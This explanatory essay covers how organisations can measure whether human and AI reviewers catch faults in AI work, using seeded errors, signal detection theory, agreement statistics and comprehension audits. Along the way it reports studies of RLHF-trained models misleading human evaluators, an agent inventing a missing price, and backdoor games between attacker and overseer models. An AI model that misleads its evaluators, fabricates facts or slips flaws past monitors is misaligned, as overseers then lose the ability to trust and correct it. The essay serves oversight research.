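An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection probability by giving them work with known faults. The invented team could use this method to find out whether its engineers catch 70%, 50% or 25% of defects, which it could not tell from its review log. Suppose someone adds 100 changes to the quarter's review queue, each with a seeded error (a known error placed among real outputs). If reviewers find 50 of these errors, they probably find about half of the real defects too. The 95% interval is about 40% to 60%, which rules out both 25% and 70%.

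Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them before release, because reviewers will miss some.

### Choosing the errors

The estimate is accurate only to the extent that seeded errors resemble real ones. If the seeded errors are easier to spot, reviewers will look better than they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this problem with a careful design. It tests AI systems that review scientific papers, but the same design would work with people. Each paper comes in one clean copy and three faulty ones. Each faulty copy contains four errors, one each in the mathematics, numbers and citations, and one of a more general kind. Across the three copies, each type of error appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. Spreading the errors out keeps each copy fairly realistic, and the clean copies show how often a reviewer objects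 to sound work.

Test designers can easily leave out a whole kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness.

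Planted mistakes can also help estimate how many real ones a checker missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. In 60 of the papers, human researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it had flagged, or about four per paper. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so if it catches the same share of real ones, the 60 papers contain about 438, or about seven per paper. But it caught 67% of the planted mistakes in mathematics and only 54% of those in cross-references, so the estimate depends on how common each kind is in real papers.

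Some tasks have a known answer even if nobody has planted an error. A programming problem may come with thorough tests that the reviewer doesn't see. Other answers emerge later. Experts can record whether they would approve a research result, and the organisation can score their verdicts once someone has tried to replicate it. An organisation can also show reviewers the code that caused past incidents, as Anthropic did with its automated reviewer.

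### Discrimination and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything. Because Litvak did not measure false alarms, we can't tell whether the system that caught 71 errors is better than the others at recognising faults or just flags more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems, who look for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because of a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training.

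In the standard model, a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes some threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer objects to, which is the detection probability, and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer objects to. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of zero means the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad. The threshold, measured from the average sound output, is −z(F), and a higher threshold means a more lenient reviewer.

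| Reviewers | Errors caught (H) | Sound work flagged (F) | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Later, if more lenient | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Later, if worse at judging | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.84 |

In both later cases reviewers miss 40% of errors, twice as many as at the start. The lenient reviewers can still tell good work from bad as well as before, so a manager could fix the problem by asking them to object more readily and accepting the extra false alarms. This would be a poor remedy for reviewers whose judgement has got worse, because they would have to flag about 40% of the sound work to catch 80% of errors again. Those reviewers need more time, better tools, more expertise or simpler work to review.

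### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and the model shows why this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose that reviewers want to make as few mistakes as possible and count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a share p of outputs is faulty, their best threshold is

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 1.68 and half of the outputs faulty, experts catch 80% of errors and flag 20% of sound work. If only 5% of outputs are faulty, the threshold for objecting that minimizes total mistakes is so high that experts catch just 18% of errors. It is that high because most outputs that look mildly suspicious are then sound.

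Reviewers don't calculate thresholds, but they learn from experience that most of their doubts are unfounded. They also have good reason to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad and 5% of the work is faulty, reviewers using the best threshold catch 68% of errors and flag 11% of sound outputs. Boredom probably has the opposite effect, since people who have found nothing for hours may stop looking closely, which would also lower d′.

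Better AI systems could therefore make reviewers less effective. In the version where both mistakes count equally, halving the share of faulty outputs from 5% to 2.5% cuts the share of errors that reviewers catch from 18% to 9%. Fewer errors get past review overall, but only because the AI makes fewer of them.

It also means a test in which half the items are faulty will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their ordinary work. Seeding ordinary work with known defects avoids most of this problem. If 2.5% of the invented team's 4,800 reviewed changes have a defect, adding 100 seeded changes raises the defective share to only about 4.5%.

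### Experiments on human accuracy

Early experiments tested whether AI could help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In some summaries, writers had deliberately planted a misleading flaw that the researchers knew about, and people with AI help found it 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although the flaws in their own answers were harder to find.

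In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training can also make faults harder for people to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic stand-in for the human raters. The researchers compared models before and after this training. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge answers to questions about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes each to judge programs, which they could run and test. The evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an output.

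After the training, the models were hardly more often right, but people approved far more of their wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong combined, which is worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators tend to write.

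The models were small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The effect also depends on what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often.

More recent experiments test people who check agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task in the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

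The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also varied by format, which may explain some of the difference. People who approved a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

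For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original one. Half of the answers participants judged were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. But participants who approved a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The new interface helped people who spotted an error do so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

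In a study with more planted errors, experts caught fewer than half of them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with scores and explanations from an AI judge. The researchers had planted 26 errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

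Under the model, experts with this d′ would have caught about 61% of the errors if they had been willing to flag 20% of correct scores. Reluctance to object therefore explains some of the misses, but even with that willingness, experts would have missed nearly two in five errors. Dong and colleagues had one researcher decide the correct scores, partly with the help of the AI's comments, so those scores are themselves open to question.

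Experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They changed their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where it was correct. They may have seen no need, since they had already given their own rating. But an organisation should record what reviewers do as well as what they notice. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes both detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among its proposed measures of effective oversight.

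The unaltered scores seem to have helped. The experts' average error on them fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's judgement. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may account for some of the gain. The AI judge also detected that a biology video put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

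Finding judges with enough knowledge is harder still for original research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They confidently rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Few people could have been better qualified, since these reviewers had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the agents' papers were poor enough for the verdicts to stand.

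The experiment measures how good the agents' research is but not how accurate the judges are. The same limit applies to the AI reviewer that the agents used to check their drafts, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer may have been recognising bad work or rejecting everything. To find out, someone would have to give it both good and bad papers without revealing which were which.

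### When AI systems outgrow their judges

Nobody knows how quickly human accuracy falls as AI systems become more capable, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the question with AI models as the overseers. Their models played four games in which an overseer has to catch or resist an opponent, for example by spotting a backdoor (hidden harmful behaviour) in a program. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

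chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. If the overseer's rating stays the same, its win rate falls to 36% when the opponent gains 100 points and to 9% when the opponent gains a total of 400.

Each rating applies to one game, and general ability affected the ratings differently in each game. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because more capable attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

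Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 52% in debate but only 10% in the backdoor game. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary review, because the opponents in these games were trying to win, whereas most defects in delegated work are probably accidental. The differences between games are more useful, because they suggest that reviewers may keep up with new models on one kind of task while falling behind on another. A test of human judges should therefore cover several kinds of task.

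### A repeated accuracy panel

None of these experiments tests human judges in the same way over several generations of models. Wen and colleagues come closest, with two versions of the same model. It is unclear whether anyone has run a longer series, and AI companies could have done so privately.

In 2024, people rejected 52% of wrong programs from a trained model. In 2026, people recognised 54% of an agent's wrong answers and 44% of the planted errors in an AI judge's scores. Combining these results would not show a trend, because the experiments differed in their tasks, participants, time limits and share of faulty items.

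A series of tests needs the same conditions in every round. Evaluators should have comparable expertise and get the same instructions, rewards and time for each item. Rewards matter because a bonus for finding faults would make evaluators readier to object. The share of faulty items should also stay the same, since changing it could have a similar effect. AI tools will improve, so the organisation could run one part of the test without AI help, to show what people can do alone, and another with whatever tools reviewers currently use, to show how well the organisation is checking in practice.

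Evaluators also need comparable material to inspect for each model. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records of the agent's steps that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. If one model's outputs came with those records and the next model's did not, evaluators' accuracy could fall even if the errors themselves were no harder to see.

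Each round should combine anchor items from a stable set with fresh items from the newest model. Comparing the two helps show whether the judges or the work has changed.

| Round | d′ on anchor items | d′ on fresh items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | 1.7 | Starting point |
| Later, case A | 1.7 | 1.1 | The new model's errors are harder to see |
| Later, case B | 1.1 | 1.1 | The evaluators have become worse at judging |

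Case B might arise because evaluators have lost skills they now leave to AI, or because the organisation has recruited less experienced evaluators. Testing some of the same people in each round would help distinguish these causes.

For example, 40 evaluators could each judge 10 anchor items and 10 fresh ones twice a year, with half of each set faulty. Each round would give 200 judgements of faulty items and 200 of sound ones per set. A fall in d′ from 1.7 to 1.1 would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly clear evidence of a real decline. With only 50 judgements of faulty items and 50 of sound ones, the same fall would be 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The true precision would be somewhat lower, because judgements by the same person or about the same item tend to be correlated. At ten minutes per item, each round would take about 133 hours of expert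 time.

A panel with half of its items faulty is suitable for tracking d′, which in the model does not depend on how common errors are. Readiness to object does depend on how common they are, so the organisation can track it better by seeding errors in ordinary work and having a second expert check whether reviewers' other objections were justified.

Anchor items become less useful over time. Evaluators may remember them or discuss them with colleagues, so each person should see an item only once, and the organisation should hold some back for later rounds. The errors in old items may also stop resembling those that current models make. An organisation can replace a few anchors at a time and use the rest to compare one round with the next.

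Fresh items are harder to prepare correctly because someone has to know which ones are faulty. If experts decide this by inspecting the outputs, they will label an output as sound when they miss its errors. Evaluators who miss the same errors would then be scored as correct for accepting those outputs, and the panel would look best on the tasks that had become too hard for everyone. Tasks with automatic checks avoid this problem. Tasks whose outcomes become known later also avoid it, but their scores may arrive after the next model is in use.

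## Disagreement between evaluators

An organisation can give the same output to two evaluators separately and compare their verdicts, even when nobody knows which outputs are faulty. If both approve it, they may have missed the same fault. If only one approves it, either one of them has made a mistake or they are applying different standards.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured disagreement in its own peer review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which two committees reviewed each of 882 papers without knowing that the other committee existed. They reached opposite decisions on 203 papers. The organisers then showed the people who had overseen these reviews what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the overseers called the paper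 a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

### Why evaluators disagree

Evaluators may disagree because of noise, meaning that the same person could have decided differently on another day. They may also have different values, as when two reviewers agree that a result is correct but modest, and only one thinks that is enough. Their expertise may differ too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one sometimes found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Finally, the work may be too hard for either evaluator to judge, so both are partly guessing.

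An organisation that wants to know whether its evaluators are keeping up should care most about disagreements caused by unequal expertise or by the difficulty of the work. It can measure noise by giving evaluators the same item again months later, and identify differences in values by asking them to record the faults they found separately from their verdict. A disagreement caused by unequal expertise usually ends when one evaluator shows the other the flaw. If two experts still can't settle a factual question after plenty of time to discuss it, the work is probably too hard for them to evaluate.

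Verdicts alone don't show which of these causes produced a disagreement. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed reviewers' scores from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. After allowing for some reviewers being more generous than others, it found that about half of the remaining variation was particular to the individual reviewer. That half could include noise and differences in values and expertise.

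### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither evaluator is paying attention. Suppose two evaluators each approve 95% of items at random. On average, they both approve 90.25% of items and both reject 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer approves,

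κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, which is what the two random reviewers would get. The counts from the NeurIPS experiments give these values:

| Decision | Papers | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
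| Select for a talk or spotlight, 2021 | 882 | 95% | 94% | 0.08 |

The committees agreed most often about which papers deserved a talk or spotlight, but this was almost entirely because each selected so few. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. They agreed on acceptance more often than they would have by chance, but in both years each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

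The 2021 acceptance figures count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, although neither committee made a final decision on them. Without these papers, agreement is 73% and kappa is 0.31. Either way, there is no clear sign that reviewing became less consistent between 2014 and 2021, while submissions grew more than fivefold.

Reviewers can be consistent and still judge papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by their number of references, which would be consistent but not correct. They also found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers later cited them, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

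Kappa can fall as an AI system improves, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same, because it depends on how common faults are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones, independently. They agree on 82% of items however common faults are. If half of the outputs are faulty, kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it is 0.25, because the reviewers now approve most items and would often agree by chance. To track kappa over time, an organisation should therefore use a set of items with a fixed share of faults.

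A similar problem affects GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI models, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. On a public subset of 220 tasks, pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. If one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, which would be 50% if graders picked a winner by tossing a coin and 56% if they picked at random between a win, a loss and a tie.

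Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If experts prefer the professional's work 90% of the time, two experts will agree on 82% of comparisons by chance alone, compared with 50% if they prefer the professional's work half the time. Agreement is therefore likely to fall somewhat as AI work approaches professional quality, even if experts judge it as well as before.

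### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers can also help estimate how many defects neither of them found. Suppose one finds 40 defects in a batch of work, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so they seem to catch about half of all defects. If their 30 defects are half of the total, there are 60. In general,

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

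Together the reviewers found 50 different defects, so there are probably about 10 more that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The method assumes that the reviewers find defects independently. Suppose there are really 100 defects, 40 of which neither reviewer can recognise. Of the remaining 60, one reviewer could still find 40 and the other 30, with 20 in common. The method would again give an estimate of 60 defects in total and 10 missed, when the reviewers had actually missed 50. Even if they could recognise every defect, two reviewers would tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

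If reviewers look for different things, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The formula gives about 169 papers, or nearly one in five. But Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure what to flag, so the small overlap may mostly reflect confusion about the standard. The estimate is also very imprecise, since it would rise to 253 if the committees had two papers in common instead of three.

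Pairing a person with an AI reviewer could cause the same problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several noted that the AI reviewer had examined the authors' code, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. A person and an AI may find more defects than two people would, but the formula would overestimate how many remain.

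### Correlated errors between AI evaluators

Two AI reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

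The effect on a panel depends on ρ, the average correlation between its members' errors. A panel of n judges has about as much independent information as

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Panel of AI judges | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language questions | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
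| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The models' errors became more correlated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth about two independent judges, and that panels of ten people are worth four to six. This comparison favours people, because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answers, so an error that most of them shared would count as correct. But the models were also worth only about two judges on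 another task, which had fixed answers.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the leading models in the table. Each correctly chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on about 0.6% of items. Instead, pairs were both wrong on about 5% of items, 7.7 times as often. When one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

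Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than it seems. The judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, had an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in error correlation between pairs of leading models from the same company and pairs from different companies. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open one. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of 11 models was right slightly less often than the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

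Majority votes can also hide a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model. An organisation that uses an AI panel should therefore record dissenting verdicts and have people review some of them.

### When one AI system approves another's work

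These results are relevant to the warning by Catalini and colleagues that AI checkers share the blind spots of AI workers. Suppose an AI worker gets 10% of tasks wrong, and an AI checker approves 95% of the correct work. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, about 2% of the approved work is wrong. If shared blind spots mean it catches only 30%, about 8% is wrong.

Shared errors can also distort comparisons between the models being judged. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that would make the same mistake marks it as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report that a Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% correct and the smaller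 Qwen model 41%.

AI review of AI work can still catch flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised security flaws in 70 of 89 vulnerable programs they had written. The researchers had asked specifically about security. Every program was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the models would have raised false alarms.

A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what code should do, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. If whoever wrote the code misunderstood the task, the reviewer may pick up the same misunderstanding from the code. Giving the reviewer the original request would help, even if the same model does both the writing and the reviewing.

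It is less clear how much a different model would help in code review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely reveal which model an AI product used. It proposes planting known defects in pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the pull request's author, a related model and an independent one.

### When a change in disagreement is a warning

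Rising disagreement about facts, such as whether a proof is valid, is a warning if the evaluators have similar expertise and use the same standard. It is more worrying if discussion no longer settles these disputes. If evaluators disagree only about whether a sound result is important enough, the organisation may just need a clearer standard. Disagreement may also rise because the AI's work has become about as good as the alternative, which makes more of the comparisons close.

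Individual disagreements are also worth investigating, even when the official answer supports one side. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a correct software fix. In 18 of them, the reviewer pointed out a real defect that was also in the official fix.

Falling disagreement is a warning if evaluators have become less independent. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 faulty outputs, and each independently catches 70. They disagree about 42 and both miss nine. Then both start relying on the same AI summary, which mentions the faults in 60 outputs. If they object only to those 60, they never disagree, but they miss 40 faulty outputs instead of nine. The two-reviewer formula would give an estimate of zero missed, since both reviewers found the same 60. The same could happen if reviewers see each other's verdicts before giving their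 own.

To detect this, an organisation could follow NeurIPS and send a random tenth of its work to a second reviewer without telling either reviewer. In half of those cases, the second reviewer would work without the AI summary. If reviewers agree much more often when both have the summary, some of their agreement comes from the summary. In-depth audits of randomly chosen cases could then show whether the summary is leading them to the right answer or to the same mistake.

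## Whether the people responsible understand the work

A reviewer can be right to approve a change without understanding it. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that a company uses to retry failed payments. An engineer runs the tests, replays last month's payments, gets the same totals and approves the change. The change is sound, so a test of her accuracy would count her approval as correct. But she couldn't explain why customers never pay twice when the bank's reply arrives late. The agent gave each payment a unique reference, and the bank rejects a second payment with the same one. A year later the company moves to a bank that ignores these references, and nobody expects double charges because nobody knew what had prevented them.

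Testing can often substitute for understanding, and programmers rely every day on compilers whose workings they couldn't explain. A test for late replies would have exposed the fault as soon as the company tried the new bank. But somebody has to think of that test, and the people most likely to do so are those who know how the code works. Testing therefore becomes a worse substitute for understanding as conditions move away from the ones people tested.

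### How much understanding oversight needs

*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least understanding of a task that people must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. This is less than they would need to do the work by hand. A software developer can forget the syntax of a language but must be able to reason about how a program could fail and what its design is meant to achieve. A doctor can use AI to reach a diagnosis but must still be able to list the plausible alternatives and notice contradictions. Vigilance alone doesn't meet this standard, because someone who sees that a result is wrong may be unable to work out which assumption failed.

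Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening gradually. AI assistance hides gaps in people's knowledge until something unusual happens. This explains why a failure would look sudden, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability has a threshold. A team's understanding, and the share of unusual problems it can handle, could decline steadily without anyone noticing until a serious problem arrives. In that case there is no natural pass mark, and somebody has to choose one.

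### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a piece of AI research should have to pass an oral examination in which they explain it to independent auditors. They call each piece of research a contribution. A contribution could be a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and may include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it agents did.

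Auditors select some contributions for their importance or novelty, some for signs of inattention, and some at random. They study the code, results and records before telling anyone involved. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, but they must continue the audit if the contribution was selected at random.

Short notice is the main defence against cramming. Contributors learn about the audit when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place too soon for them to fill gaps in their understanding. If they miss the deadline, the company must treat the contribution as failed until the meeting happens. Auditors also ask what people understood when they approved the work, look for records from that time, and probe answers that sound rehearsed. These defences are probably weaker for a small contribution,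 which an able engineer could learn in an evening. Someone who crams successfully does understand the work afterwards, but the result would overstate how well people understand the contributions that nobody audited.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. How much they have to know depends on the subject.

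| Required depth | Subjects | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, and the process the team followed | Someone on the team can answer each question adequately |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Someone can show that they gave the question due consideration |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

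The standard applies to the team, so no single person has to know everything, but a document that contains the answer is not enough. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes collective understanding as people's capacity to find and combine each other's expertise. The third row of the table is a sensible concession, since nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. But it also means a company could pass every audit without understanding the behaviour of the model it built.

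Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with a fictional case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a system that tries out versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Every pull request has passed review, and the team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a trial that stops early, and the leader says that the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials. An aborted trial could therefore have come first, and nobody knows whether one ever did.

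The auditors fail this team because one critical gap is enough to fail. They can give a conditional pass, with a deadline, if the gap is in a less important area or arose because an expert left. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

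Bad research can still pass. In a second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd test result for unsound reasons, but he knows what he did and can discuss the weakness. The auditors pass him and recommend more rigour. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, so a company would need deep audits as well.

When a release is at stake, managers may look for someone to blame. Bodkin and colleagues would ban disciplinary action against contributors and make a manager or executive responsible for the repair. That should help, but colleagues will still know whose work held up a release. Managers may also have caused the problem. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, for example, the chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output. Auditors could allow for this by recording how much time contributors had to read the work.

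### What the audits could detect, and what they would cost

Like deep audits, random comprehension audits can easily miss rare failures. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well as sample at random. Their figures also assume that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors recognise only half and 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 90% chance of exposing a failure, and reaching 99% takes 35.

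Nobody has piloted the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits over about three months, without binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' induction. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily afford, although few people are qualified to do the work. Delayed releases would cost more, but a trial without binding consequences can't measure that cost.

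Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if almost everyone passed a trial, it could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance. One of their criteria for success is that auditors agree on at least 90% of ratings, but auditors who pass almost everything could reach that figure by chance. A better check would be to include some people who are known to lack understanding. For instance, engineers who had no part in a contribution could study it for two days and then pose as the people who made it. If auditors passed them, the company would know that people can pass by cramming.

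Code interviews in programming courses may be the closest thing to a comprehension audit in regular use. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), students could use AI for their assignments but had to discuss their code in person. In a survey, 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 65% said the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. These are students' opinions, so they don't show how much more anyone understood.

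### Proxies for understanding

Audits can cover only a small part of the work, so Bodkin and colleagues also suggest five families of proxy measures, most of which come from transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents.

| Family | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and whether they keep them up to date | An AI system may have drafted the instructions |
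| Interaction depth | How often people question, investigate and redirect an agent | Confused people also ask many questions |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at the output | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate it is, and how much people revise it | Agents can write accurate documents that nobody reads |
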